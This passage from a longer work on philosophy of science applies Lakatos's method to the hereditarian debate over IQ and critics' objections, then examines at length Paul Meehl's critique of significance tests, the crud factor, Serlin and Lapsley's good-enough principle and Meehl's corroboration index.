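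That argument was more careful than its critics sometimes allowed. Sesardic (2000), in *Race, IQ and Heritability*, complained that prominent philosophers had attacked hereditarians without mastering the science. Jensen asked how different two environments would have to be to produce the gap, rather than simply carrying heritability over from individuals to groups. If heritability is 0.75, the environment accounts for a quarter of the variance. The variance of IQ is 15² = 225, a quarter of that is about 56, and the square root is 7.5, so one standard deviation of environment corresponds to 7.5 points. For a 15-point gap to be wholly environmental, the average black American's environment would have to be two standard deviations worse than the average white American's, which Jensen thought implausible.

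By the same arithmetic, the environment of 1932 would have to be nearly two standard deviations worse than that of 1978, because 14 / 7.5 is about 1.9. Genes did not cause the gain, so either Jensen's calculation is wrong or environments can differ by more than he supposed. In 2001 William Dickens and Flynn suggested that the calculation goes wrong because a child with a small genetic advantage reads more, enters better classes and finds cleverer friends, and twin researchers count the effect of all this as genetic. If so, environmental influences can be powerful even where heritability is high.

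Egeland holds that the gains reflect specialised abilities and not *g*. If so, they bear less on the gap, which Jensen believed was largely a gap in *g*. But Jensen based his calculations on IQ scores, and the gains are in those scores.

The Flynn effect removed one of the hereditarians' main arguments about groups, but a strict Lakatosian appraiser would still leave the ranking much as Urbach had it. Environmentalists had not predicted the gains, so they get no credit for explaining them afterwards. Hereditarians had predicted the opposite. Raymond Cattell warned in the 1930s that British intelligence was falling because parents with low scores had more children, but the average score of Scottish eleven-year-olds rose between 1932 and 1947. Lakatos let programmes survive failed predictions, however, and in 1962 American researchers showed that Cattell had overlooked the many people with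 low scores who have no children.

### Adoption and sibling genomes

Adoption separates the parents who supply a child's genes from those who supply the home. In 1989 Christiane Capron and Michel Duyme compared 38 French adoptees. Children with well-off adoptive parents scored about 12 IQ points higher than those with poor adoptive parents, and children with well-off birth parents scored about 15 points higher than those with poor birth parents. The sample was small, and the birth parents' effect may reflect conditions in the womb as well as genes. In 2015 Kenneth Kendler and colleagues studied 436 sets of Swedish brothers in which at least one brother was raised by his birth parents and another by adoptive parents, who were usually better educated. At 18 the adopted brothers scored 4.4 points higher.

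These results count against the environmentalist core, because they show that birth parents influence children they did not raise. They also count against the view that high heritability means a better home makes little difference.

Geneticists now compare siblings. If a genetic variant is common in towns with good schools, people who carry it will do better on tests even if it has no effect on the brain. Siblings grow up in the same town, and which of them inherits the variant is random, so a difference between them is much better evidence that the variant itself matters. Laurence Howe and colleagues compared about 178,000 siblings in 2022. Genetic associations with years of schooling shrank by almost half, and those with cognitive scores by less. A good part of what earlier studies had attributed to a person's own genes came from family background and from the tendency of similar people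 to marry.

In November 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues published results from the whole genomes of about 350,000 unrelated British people. On average across 34 traits, they recovered about 88% of the heritability that researchers estimate from relatives. This supports the hereditarians' expectation that the missing genetic influence would be found in the DNA. But because the team compared unrelated people, its method cannot separate the effects of genes from those of family background as a sibling comparison can, which matters for traits like schooling. Turkheimer also points out that nobody can yet describe how particular genes lead to particular scores, and the hereditarian programme needs such mechanisms to keep predicting new facts.

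Neither kind of study helps explain the gap between black and white Americans. Siblings have the same ancestry, so comparing them doesn't show why the averages of two populations differ. Genetic scores built from Europeans' DNA predict much less well in people of African descent, so using them to compare groups is unreliable.

### Hereditarians repeat the appraisal

In 2005 Rushton and Jensen applied Lakatos's method to the black–white gap in IQ, citing Urbach as their model. They compared a "culture-only" programme, in which genes explain none of the gap, with a hereditarian programme, in which genes explain half. They assigned intermediate positions to one programme or the other according to whether they predict a significant genetic contribution. After reviewing ten kinds of evidence, they concluded in favour of the hereditarian programme, which they themselves supported.

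The June 2005 issue of *Psychology, Public Policy, and Law* printed several commentaries with Rushton and Jensen's paper, including critical ones by Robert Sternberg and Richard Nisbett. Nisbett objected mainly to the choice of facts. He thought Rushton and Jensen had ignored or misread the most direct evidence, such as a 1961 study of children born to German women and American soldiers after the war. Children of black soldiers had an average IQ of 96.5, and children of white soldiers 97. The army had screened its recruits by test, so the fathers did not represent their groups perfectly, but if the gap between the groups were half genetic, the children's scores should probably have differed more.

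Rushton and Jensen also relied on Richard Lynn's average IQ of 70 for sub-Saharan Africa. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues later found that Lynn had left out many samples with higher scores, and put the average nearer 80. They also doubted that the tests measured the same thing there as elsewhere. Such choices of data matter more in an appraisal than in an ordinary review, because the appraiser uses them to judge a whole programme. In 2020 Rushton's former department at the University of Western Ontario condemned his research on race as deeply flawed.

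Turkheimer, in *Origin of Race Differences in Intelligence Is Not a Scientific Question*, argues that the dispute over group differences is not really about data. He says hereditarians want to look scientific so that nobody takes them for racists, and their opponents so that nobody thinks they fear the findings. He goes too far, since the data on the German children and the Flynn effect did weaken Jensen's case. But he is right that both sides can use a label like "progressive" for more than its technical meaning. Lakatos intended it as a provisional score for a programme's predictions, and a reader who meets it in an argument about school funding or integration will probably take it to mean that the programme's claims are true.

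## Meehl on why significance tests barely test psychological theories

Urbach's comparison, like every appraisal that follows Lakatos, depended on a list of confirmed predictions. Psychologists usually use a significance test to decide whether data confirm a prediction. Paul Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, argued that a theory with no truth in it will pass about half of these tests if the studies are precise enough. Meehl was a clinical psychologist at the University of Minnesota and a past president of the American Psychological Association. Talking with him in Minneapolis in 1969 led Lakatos to improve part of his main essay on research programmes.

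### How a significance test works

Meehl's example was the question of whether girls are brighter than boys. Suppose a researcher tests 100 girls and 100 boys, and the girls' average IQ is 5 points higher. Another 200 children would have given a different gap, so the researcher needs to know whether chance in choosing the children could explain this one.

The researcher first supposes that girls and boys in the population have the same average, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15. If the null hypothesis is true, the gap between two samples of 100 will vary around zero with a standard deviation of 15 × √(2/100), or about 2.1 points. The observed gap of 5 points is about 2.4 times that. A gap at least that large in the girls' favour would arise by chance about once in 100 samples, and this frequency, 0.01, is the p-value. By convention, psychologists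 reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, call the result significant, and conclude that girls score higher on average.

A researcher who follows this rule will reject a true null hypothesis no more than 5% of the time, but may also miss a real difference. The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and it rises as researchers test more people or measure them more accurately.

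The conclusion concerns only the two averages. Most psychologists want to support a theory about why the averages differ, which is a much stronger claim. Meehl thought that competent psychologists knew this but still let a small p-value raise their confidence in the theory. If chance alone would produce the result only once in a thousand samples, they felt almost that sure of the theory.

David Lykken, Meehl's colleague at Minnesota, gave an example in 1968. Another psychologist had proposed that some patients unconsciously believe that women conceive through the mouth and give birth through the anus. He expected these patients to have eating disorders and also to see frogs in inkblots, because a frog has a single opening for waste and reproduction. In hospital records, 19 of 31 patients who had seen frogs had eating disorders, compared with 5 of 31 who had not. The result was highly significant,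 but Lykken's colleagues told him they found the theory hardly more believable than before. He concluded that statistical significance was "perhaps the least important attribute of a good experiment".

### The paradox

A theory in physics usually predicts a number, and physicists test it by checking whether the measured value differs from that number by more than measurement error. The theory's prediction is the null hypothesis, so better instruments make it easier to catch a false theory. A psychologist's theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another. The null hypothesis is then the claim the psychologist hopes to reject, and better measurement makes it easier to reject.

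This would do little harm if null hypotheses in psychology were often true, but Meehl argued that they almost never are. Suppose a researcher tests whether schoolchildren's colour-naming speed differs by their fathers' religion. Even these seemingly unrelated things are linked, because religion goes with social class, and class goes with vocabulary and eagerness to please teachers. Children from churches with more elaborate rituals may also pay more attention to colour. Two religious groups would have exactly the same average speed only if every such influence were equal in both, or if the differences happened to cancel out.

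Meehl then imagined two urns, one containing every possible theory about some part of psychology and the other every possible experiment. A researcher draws one of each at random and pretends that the theory predicts a higher score for the first of the experiment's two groups. Since the groups almost always differ a little, the prediction will be right half the time. If the test is powerful enough to detect any difference, half of these meaningless predictions will pass.

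A small calculation shows that larger samples make one kind of test easier to pass and the other harder. Suppose the true gap between two groups is 1.5 IQ points, for reasons that appear in neither of two theories. A coin toss decides which group the first theory predicts will score higher. The second theory predicts a gap of exactly 3 points, which is in the right direction but twice the true size. The first passes if the measured gap is significant in the predicted direction, and the second passes unless the measured gap differs significantly from 3 points.

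| People in each group | Chance that the coin-toss theory passes | Chance that the 3-point theory passes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6% | 94% |
| 100 | 9% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 39% |
| 10,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

With 1,000 people in each group, for example, the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.67 points. A coin-toss theory will pass 72% of the time if it picked the right direction and almost never if it picked the wrong one, so on average it passes 36% of the time. The 3-point theory is more likely to pass in small studies, because they cannot distinguish a gap of 1.5 points from one of 3. As the samples grow, its chance of passing falls towards zero, while the coin-toss theory's chance rises towards one half.

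Meehl compared a psychologist's successful prediction to a correct forecast of rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half the days in April. He expected real theories to succeed somewhat more than half the time in a perfect test, since even his late grandmother's ideas about people had some truth in them.

### The crud factor

The evidence that null hypotheses are almost always false came from a questionnaire that the University of Minnesota gave to 57,000 high-school seniors in 1966. Meehl and Lykken compared 45 facts about them, such as birth order, religion, hobbies and whether they liked school. Meehl (1990) reported in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* that 92% of the 990 pairs were significantly related. For example, 83% of Baptist pupils said they enjoyed dancing, compared with 68% of Lutherans.

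Meehl found the same thing in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire of 550 statements that people mark as true or false of themselves. Among about 25,000 men and 25,000 women tested at the Mayo Clinic, the sexes differed significantly on all but 43 statements. They differed on "I like poetry", but also on "My hands and feet are usually warm enough".

By 1990 Meehl was calling this the crud factor: in the social sciences, "everything correlates to some extent with everything else". He stressed that these correlations are real. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) repeats his warning that crud is neither a Type I nor a Type II error. A larger sample therefore does not remove it. The failed replications of the 2010s are a separate problem, because there the reported effect often did not reappear.

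Meehl calculated that relationships between arbitrary variables would often reach significance even in samples of ordinary size, not just enormous ones. Suppose that two variables picked at random in some field typically have a correlation of 0.30. If a researcher splits people into a high and a low half on the first variable, the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations on that variable, and so by about 1.6 × 0.30 = 0.48 standard deviations on the second. With 37 people in each half, a typical number in the journals Meehl looked through, a test has about a 64% chance of detecting that difference. A theory that guesses the direction at random will then pass about one time in three, six or seven times the 5% that psychologists assume.

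The result depends heavily on the assumed correlation of 0.30. *Respect your elders (2013)*, a blog post, cites Lykken's 1968 estimate that unrelated variables share 4–5% of their variance, a correlation of about 0.20. A correlation of 0.20 would lower the chance in Meehl's example to about 20%. Some psychologists now suggest 0.10 as an upper figure for certain fields, which would lower the chance to about 9%.

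Later data mostly favour the lower figures. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* found that 95% of the non-significant correlations in one sample of studies lay between 0 and 0.21. These were larger on average than chance would produce, and crud is one possible explanation. *Recalibrating expectations about effect size* found that even attention problems and impulsivity correlated below 0.20 in the ABCD study, a very large survey of American children. Traits with no obvious connection should correlate even more weakly. Meehl had supported his 0.30 partly with correlations of 0.35 to 0.40 between scales of the same questionnaire, and correlations in the ABCD data are also stronger within one questionnaire than between two.

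So Meehl probably overstated the problem for studies of 74 people. But samples have grown, and his paradox is that larger samples make the test easier to pass. With a crud factor of only 0.10 and 1,000 people in each half, the random guess passes 49% of the time. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* raises the same concern about studies of 400 people or more, in which a correlation as small as 0.10 is significant.

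One response is to change the null hypothesis. *The Crud Factor*, an interactive web page, proposes asking whether a correlation is large compared with those of random pairs of variables in the same field. Suppose the correlations of random pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10, and a researcher finds a correlation of 0.12 among 10,000 people. In the ordinary test, this result is 12 standard errors from zero, which counts as overwhelming evidence. Compared with random pairs, it is only 1.2 standard deviations from zero, and about 23% of such pairs would be at least as strongly correlated. If the effect of a real cause is no larger than this background, even the best rule that looks only at correlations will misclassify about 31% of cases. Random assignment avoids this limit because people's existing traits no longer determine which group they are in.

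In 1967 Meehl thought his argument also applied, though more weakly, to experiments of that kind, because almost any treatment affects attention or mood a little. He cited a finding that people memorise nonsense syllables better when they can smell peppermint. By 1990 he had limited the claim to studies that depend on traits people bring with them, although Lykken thought this was too cautious.

In *Crud (Re)Defined*, Orben and Lakens (2020) found that researchers often mention crud to dismiss effects they consider too small to matter. Meehl was concerned instead with whether an effect supports a theory. A small effect may matter a great deal to a doctor, for instance, and still be no reason to believe the theory that predicted it.

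### Theories that fade away

If confirmations are this easy to get, research on a theory may go on for years without settling anything. Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, thought this was normal in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as personality, social and clinical psychology. Astronomers and geneticists tend either to build a theory into accepted knowledge or to abandon it when the facts go against it. In soft psychology, he wrote, people are enthusiastic about a theory at first, then negative results and excuses pile up, and eventually they lose interest.

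His first example was "level of aspiration", the standard of performance that people set for themselves. In the late 1930s and early 1940s psychologists measured it in schizophrenics, delinquents and honours students, and hoped it would explain subjects as different as mental illness and politics. By the 1970s some textbooks no longer mentioned it, although nobody had refuted it. His second example was the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals. In 1973 Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers from the previous decade and concluded that psychologists still did not know whether this was true of real groups.

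Meehl blamed significance tests only in part. He also listed 20 features of human beings that make them hard to study, including how people react to one another and the importance of events that nobody recorded. He predicted that attachment theory and dissonance theory would fade as the risky shift had, but both are still in the textbooks. Their survival does not refute his complaint about theories that psychologists neither establish nor discard, because a theory can stay in that state for a long time.

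Meehl wanted theories to make risky predictions, which he illustrated with another weather forecast. If a theory correctly predicts that it will rain at some time in April, nobody is impressed. If it correctly predicts rain on exactly 7 of the 30 days, that might be luck. If it correctly names the 7 days, people should take it seriously, because there are about two million ways to choose 7 days from 30. A theory that also correctly predicts how many inches fall on each day must be getting a lot right, even if it is not exactly true. Meehl later developed this idea into a proposal for scoring theories.

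### Phoney corroborations

Lakatos had read Meehl's 1967 paper and Lykken's by the time he finished his essay on research programmes, published in 1970. In a footnote he wondered whether the main function of statistics in the social sciences was "producing phoney corroborations". Corroboration was Popper's word for the credit that a theory earns by passing a test it could have failed. In the main text Lakatos criticized theorists, especially in social psychology, who patch their theories after each result. He wrote that they may use statistics to make a few "novel" predictions, but that their adjustments have no unifying idea and "do not add up to a genuine research programme".

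Meehl described how a clever investigator can explain away a failed prediction by blaming an auxiliary hypothesis, such as the assumption that a certain task makes people anxious. The next experiment tests that hypothesis but relies on others that are just as doubtful, and so on. Meehl thought an uncritical reader might take the series for "an integrated research program", although it had neither refuted nor corroborated any part of the theory.

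Lakatos called such changes ad hoc because they do not follow from the programme's plan. In what he called mature science, the positive heuristic specifies in advance what kind of auxiliary hypotheses scientists will need. Meehl drew a similar contrast between physics and psychology in 1978. Physicists study nuclear particles with a cyclotron, and their theory of how it works is also largely about nuclear particles. But a theory of social fear barely helps a psychologist decide whether a questionnaire measures shyness.

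Psychologists could follow Lakatos's rule against improvised changes and still get easy confirmations. They could plan carefully, list their auxiliary hypotheses in advance, and predict only which group will score higher. Lakatos asked that some of a programme's novel predictions come true, but he did not say how many. If a worthless programme makes 20 independent predictions and each has Meehl's one-in-three chance of passing, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)²⁰, which is more than 99.9%. Even if each has only a 9% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 85%.

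The crud factor can produce facts that are novel even by a strict definition. Before the Minnesota survey, probably nobody knew how many more Baptist than Lutheran pupils enjoyed dancing, so a theorist who guessed the direction would have predicted an unknown fact without using it to build the theory. The prediction would fail only under a stricter definition, which requires that a novel fact be unlikely unless the theory is true. Meehl's argument is therefore a strong reason to prefer that definition to Lakatos's others.

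Mäki noted that the method penalises programmes with few members. Meehl's argument implies that it also favours large programmes, which will look progressive because their members run more tests, whether or not their theories are good.

Low power makes the count still less reliable. Meehl imagined a chemist whose jar of test papers is only 60% litmus, while the rest give the wrong answer. If the chemist tests 100 acids, the results will split 60 to 40. A psychologist whose theory is true, but whose studies have 60% power, can expect the same split. Testing a worthless theory in very large samples should give a split of about 50 to 50. An appraiser who sees only the totals has little chance of telling the two theories apart. Meehl listed ten such influences, about half of which make good theories look bad, and concluded that the usual review of the literature on a theory in soft psychology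 is nearly impossible to interpret.

In the IQ debate, hereditarians predicted only the direction of the result for the children of married cousins, but they predicted a number for fathers and children. The second prediction was riskier, because a number is much harder to get right by accident. By Meehl's standard the second success was much stronger evidence, but it was also the one that rested on Burt's unreliable data.

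### Replies to Meehl

In 1994 the psychologist Les Leventhal argued that significance tests give theories weak support because the theories predict only the direction of an effect, and that Meehl was wrong to blame the tests, which work as they should. He thought the debate since 1967 had become too philosophical for most psychologists to follow, and he rejected every earlier solution except one, which Lykken proposed in 1968 and André Kukla revived in 1990. Under that solution, a theory should make several predictions, and psychologists should take it seriously only if all or most of them succeed.

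A worthless theory with a one-half chance on each of five independent predictions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. Under the looser standard of "all or most", it needs only four, and its chance rises to about 19%. But the predictions are often not independent. Suppose a theory predicts that churchgoers' children will do better on five school tests. If social class gives these children an advantage on the first test, it will probably give them one on all five, because scores on different tests are correlated. In the worst case, getting all five right is no harder than getting one right. Leventhal's solution works best when a theory predicts a mixed pattern, with some scores going up and others down, that no common cause would produce.

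A post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, *Heads I win, tails you lose?*, disputes a different part of Meehl's 1978 paper. Meehl had written that researchers who count a successful prediction in a theory's favour, but keep the theory when a prediction fails, seem to be playing a game they cannot lose. According to the post, this can be reasonable. When astronomers looked for the bending of starlight during the 1919 eclipse, their measurements were so imprecise that finding no bending would not have counted against Einstein's theory, but finding it was evidence for the theory. Lakatos would have agreed, since he let programmes survive failed predictions. But this defence does not apply to the typical successful prediction in psychology, because it requires that the success be unlikely if the theory is false, and the crud factor often makes it likely.

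Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, wrote in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and . . .* (2026) that he had read the 1967 paper many times without noticing its comparison with physics, which he connected with Lakatos. In physics, scientists who collect more data eventually find where their model fails and learn how to improve it, as when Kepler replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with ellipses. Psychologists who reject the null hypothesis learn only that they have enough data to fit a bigger model. But Gelman thought exact models of human behaviour are always gross simplifications, so he did not advise psychologists to imitate physicists. He wanted researchers to build the best model they can, use it until the data show where it fails, and then replace it.

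This is sensible advice for researchers, but it gives an appraiser nothing to count, since Gelman expects every model to fail and be replaced. A reader who commented on his post made a point more useful for appraisal, arguing that predicting a direction can be a severe test if people have good reason to expect the opposite. Friedman's prediction about inflation and unemployment, for example, was mainly about direction but contradicted what many economists believed at the time. To judge how much a confirmed prediction is worth, an appraiser therefore needs to know what people would have expected without the theory, and psychologists testing a theory against a difference of zero have seldom recorded that.

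## Meehl's rules for defending a theory and his corroboration index

Psychologists could also use Lakatos to defend themselves against Meehl. Serlin and Lapsley (1985), in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, argued that Meehl had judged his colleagues by Popper's standard, which physicists do not meet either. They agreed that the usual significance test was too easy to pass and proposed a way to make it harder. Meehl built on their proposal in 1990 with rules for deciding whether a theory is worth defending and an index for scoring its predictions.

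### A margin for "good enough"

In 1978 Meehl complained about reviewers who count the studies for and against a theory. He thought a theory with seven facts for it and three against was in bad shape, because one refutation should outweigh many successes. Serlin and Lapsley replied that, for Lakatos, nobody can refute a theory until a better one exists. Psychologists can therefore reasonably keep the theory and look for what went wrong in the three failures, as physicists have often done. This answers Meehl's objection about the failures well, but he also worried that the seven successes might give the theory very little support.

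Serlin and Lapsley also denied that psychology lacks research programmes. They cited Urbach's work on IQ and their own appraisal of the psychologists who followed Lawrence Kohlberg in studying moral judgement. They described the hard core of Kohlberg's programme as the claim that moral reasoning develops in stages, and its positive heuristic as improving the stage models until they fitted the evidence. They judged the programme progressive because psychologists had extended these models to new subjects, such as children's ideas about punishment. Such extensions are weaker evidence than risky predictions, since researchers who can choose the number and content of the stages can often find some that fit.

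Serlin and Lapsley (1985) accepted that Lakatos's methodology could not defend psychology if better data always made its theories easier to confirm. They proposed a "good-enough principle", which requires psychologists to state, before collecting data, how close to the prediction a result must come to count as a success. Psychologists who predict that a treatment will raise scores must also say by how much.

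The margin makes some worthless theories fail. In the coin-toss example, if the true gap is 1.5 IQ points and the psychologist must predict a gap of at least 3, the theory will almost always fail in very large samples. If the margin is 1 point, it will still pass half the time. Serlin and Lapsley answered that no psychologist chooses predictions by tossing a coin. But Meehl had used the coin toss to stand for any theory that does no better than chance, and psychologists cannot tell in advance which theories those are.

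The margin works better for a theory that predicts a number. In Serlin and Lapsley's example, the theory predicts an average of 10, and the researchers decide that a true average within half a standard deviation of 10 is close enough. Their 32 measurements have an average of 9.8 and a variance of 1.2. The null hypothesis is that the true average lies at least half a standard deviation from 10, whereas normally it would be that the true average is exactly 10. The test statistic is 32 × (9.8 − 10)² / 1.2 = 1.07. If the true average were exactly half a standard deviation away, a value below 1.38 would occur only 5% of the time, so the researchers can reject the null hypothesis and call the theory good enough.

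With the null hypothesis reversed, small or noisy studies make the theory harder to confirm. But the researchers choose the margin, and an advocate of the theory will be tempted to choose a wide one. A margin of half a standard deviation, or 7.5 IQ points, is larger than many of the effects psychologists study. Serlin and Lapsley suggested basing the margin on the error of the best technique in the field, which would limit the researchers' choice where such a technique exists.

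### Where the blame can go

Meehl gave his own rules in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990). He started from the Duhem–Quine problem and wrote out what a psychologist relies on in a typical test:

(T · Aₜ · Aᵢ · Cₚ · Cₙ) → (O₁ → O₂)

In words, if the theory and four other things are all true, then whenever researchers observe O₁ they will also observe O₂. To apply Meehl's scheme to an example that is not his, suppose a psychologist believes that shy people are afraid because they expect others to judge them harshly. Students fill in a shyness questionnaire and then give a short talk to an audience in which some people smile and some frown. The psychologist predicts that students with high shyness scores (O₁) will remember more of the frowns (O₂).

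| Part | In the example | A possible excuse if the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|
| T, the theory | Shy people expect harsh judgement | They expect it only from strangers |
| Aₜ, theoretical auxiliaries | People remember what they expected to see | People remember surprises better |
| Aᵢ, instrumental auxiliaries | The questionnaire measures shyness | Some students hid their shyness |
| Cₚ, the all-else-equal clause | Nothing else affects shy students' memory differently | Shy students were too nervous to look up |
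| Cₙ, the experimental conditions | The audience frowned as instructed | Some of them forgot |

If theory T predicts that shy students will remember more frowns and they do not, a follower of Lakatos will blame anything except the hard core of T. Meehl added that scientists may also refuse to accept the observation, and he treated changing the minor parts of the theory as a last resort. He did not say how to choose among the other responses and thought that nobody had a clear rule for it.

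Meehl insisted that an excuse for a failed prediction must apply wherever its conditions hold. If shy students missed the frowns in one experiment because they were too nervous to look up, they were presumably also too nervous in an earlier experiment in which they did notice the frowns, and the psychologist now has to explain that success. Meehl called using an excuse only where it is needed "gerrymandering the ad hockery".

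### Money in the bank

Meehl's first principle was that scientists should defend a theory only if it already has "money in the bank", meaning an impressive record of successful predictions, and its programme shows no clear signs of degenerating. His second principle, which he named after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, was that a theory earns this record only by predicting facts that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory contained no truth.

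Meehl gave the example of astronomers' present theory of the sun, which is probably wrong in some details but much nearer the truth than the Greek philosopher Anaxagoras's theory that the sun was a glowing mass of iron. When a prediction from the modern theory fails, it makes sense to check the telescope. He used Serlin and Lapsley's phrase "good enough" for a theory near enough to the truth to be worth further testing and repair.

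These principles would change some of the verdicts reached by Lakatos's method. Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently, but a young programme has no record of successful risky predictions, so under Meehl's rule its members have little reason to defend it after a failure. The behavioural theories of the firm that Latsis recommended in 1972 would have been in this position. Meehl also judged how much a fact supports a theory by how improbable the fact would be without it, whether the theorist derived the fact before or after others observed it. This standard is close to the definition of novelty under which Blaug's case for the Keynesian multiplier was strongest, but it does not stop a theorist from adjusting a theory to fit a number already known.

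### The index

To measure how strange a coincidence is, Meehl needed to know what people would have expected without the theory. He used the range of values that seem possible given everything else known about the subject, which he called the *Spielraum* (German for scope or room to move). For IQ, he suggested three standard deviations either side of the average, from 55 to 145, according to Nalborczyk's *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, a blog post on the 1990 paper.

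Meehl's corroboration index is the product of closeness and intolerance. Closeness is 1 minus the ratio of the prediction's error to the plausible range, and it is high when the result falls inside the predicted interval or just outside it. Intolerance is 1 minus the ratio of the predicted interval's width to the plausible range, and it is high when the theory allows only a few of the possible results.

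Suppose a theory predicts a correlation, which can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so the range is 2. Researchers then observe a correlation of 0.4. The table gives the scores of three possible predictions.

| Prediction | Error | Closeness | Width | Intolerance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.855 |
| Exactly −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

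The first prediction succeeds and the second narrowly fails, but the second scores much higher because it ruled out nine-tenths of the possible results and still came close. Most people would probably agree that the second theorist knows more about the subject.

In the third prediction, which is not one of Meehl's examples, the theorist got the direction wrong but still scores higher than the one who got it right, mainly because correlations near −1 or 1 are not really plausible in most of psychology. If the plausible range were −0.5 to 0.5, the three scores would be 0.50, 0.72 and 0.20, a much more sensible ranking. Appraisers would therefore have to agree on the range before comparing theories, and defenders of a theory would benefit from a wide one.

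Some theories predict the shape of a curve rather than a number, for example that learning is fast at first and then slows down. Meehl suggested judging how risky such a prediction is by surveying research in the field to find out how often each shape occurs.

Meehl defined a theory's overall score as the average of its scores in separate studies. Unlike a count of confirmed predictions, an average does not let a large programme raise its score just by running more tests. But it discards information about how many predictions the theory got right. A theory that predicts only directions and is right 20 times out of 20 scores 0.50, the same as a theory that made one such prediction and was right. If the 20 predictions are independent, coin tosses would get them all right only about once in a million attempts, which surely counts as a "damn strange coincidence". Leventhal (1994), in *Nudging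 aside Meehl's paradox*, therefore seems right to want several directional predictions judged together.

### Criticism and trials

*Psychological Inquiry* published commentaries on Meehl's article in the same issue, followed by his reply. The commentators included Serlin and Lapsley, and Siu Chow, who defended Popper's falsification. Donald Campbell, a psychologist known for his work on research design, thought Popper had introduced the idea of corroboration to avoid admitting that a successful prediction tells scientists much more than a failed one when they are exploring something unknown. Campbell also thought Popper's talk of theories getting nearer the truth had been "mere handwashing" before Meehl.

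Meehl did not claim that his formula was the best one, and two years later he wrote that it surely was not. But he would not accept imperfection as a decisive objection. He wanted critics to find out whether the index worked, and to improve it if it worked at all.

Hogarty (2000), in *Risky Predictions and Damn Strange Coincidences*, tested the index on simulated data, where she knew the true values. She varied the prediction's precision and accuracy, the sample size and the reliability of the measurements. Precision affected the score far more than accuracy did. In the table, too, the theorist who predicted the wrong direction gains more from being precise than from being right. Meehl wanted to reward bold predictions, but an index that weights boldness much more than truth would encourage psychologists to make precise guesses.

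Sample size made almost no difference to the average score, which surprised Hogarty. The index therefore avoids Meehl's paradox of 1967. But when Hogarty added an outside variable that the researchers had not controlled, the scores became biased, and she could not say in advance in which direction. Such variables produce the crud factor, so in most non-experimental studies the score would be biased by an unknown amount.

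In 2004, the year after Meehl died, the journal *Applied & Preventive Psychology* reprinted his 1978 paper with comments. In one of them, the clinical psychologist Steven Hayes objected to the whole strategy as a form of verification. Popper had wanted scientists to stop collecting successes and try to refute their theories. Meehl, who admired Popper, ended up letting scientists use a theory's past successes to justify explaining away its failures.

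Hayes has a point, but bold theories can do badly on the index. A theorist who predicts a correlation of exactly −0.9 when the true figure is 0.4 scores 0.35, less than someone who only predicted the right direction. Hayes's stronger objection is that Meehl offered guidelines but no score at which scientists should abandon a theory. Lakatos had the same problem with degenerating programmes, and the index doesn't solve it.

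### Testing the index on the history of science

Meehl thought that evidence should decide whether his index was any good, and in *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992) he proposed studying the history of science statistically, as some economists study economic history. He complained that philosophers of science argued from hand-picked cases, and that their subject by now "looks pretty much like a degenerating research program". Followers of Popper cited theories that scientists had quickly refuted. Their opponents cited William Prout, who suggested in 1815 that atomic weights are whole multiples of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, seemed to refute him, until physicists found a century later that it is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Meehl thought both sides could trade examples forever, because a rule that usually works will always have exceptions.

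Meehl's confidence in statistics came from his work on diagnosis. He knew of about 175 studies that compared the predictions of experienced clinicians with those of a simple formula or table, and the clinicians almost never did better. He thought a scientist who judges a theory faces the same kind of task, combining many pieces of evidence that differ in weight and often point in opposite directions.

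Meehl wanted to test the index first on modest theories, such as the ring structure of benzene, the transmission of tuberculosis or the way chlorophyll works, and to leave out those of Newton, Darwin and Einstein. Researchers would draw a random sample of these theories from standard textbooks and drop any that had been abandoned before many experiments were done on them. They would then read the main journals of the time and work out how each theory's score changed over the years. If the index worked, theories with high scores should have been more likely to survive in the textbooks. Meehl said he would abandon the index if a dozen theories from fields as different as geology, genetics and psychology showed almost no such correlation.

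If the results were encouraging, Meehl wanted to compare the index with the opinions of scientists at the time, to see which had been the better guide. He also proposed other measures, such as how many kinds of experiment a theory makes predictions about and whether a more basic science can explain its laws. For example, the discovery of the structure of DNA explained what a gene is made of without contradicting what geneticists already believed.

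In chemistry, a theory's survival in textbooks is a reasonable sign that it is true, but it is a poor sign in soft psychology, where unsettled theories survive too. Meehl suggested that psychologists begin with the more mature parts of their own subject. Success there would reveal little about the rest, because theories that predict only directions can never score above 0.50 on his index.

Meehl thought the project deserved as much money as mapping the human genome. His collaborator David Faust lectured on the idea about a dozen times and found that philosophers, historians and sociologists either misunderstood it or disliked it. The only professional group that responded warmly was experienced chief executives, who had lost money by trusting their own judgement over the figures. The University of Minnesota's *All Publications of Paul E. Meehl* lists two sequels to the 1992 paper, from 2002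 and 2004, but nobody seems to have carried out the sampling study on the scale he described.

### Use on real theories

The index does not seem to have come into regular use for judging real theories either. Hogarty's trial used invented data, and few psychologists make predictions precise enough to score much above 0.50.

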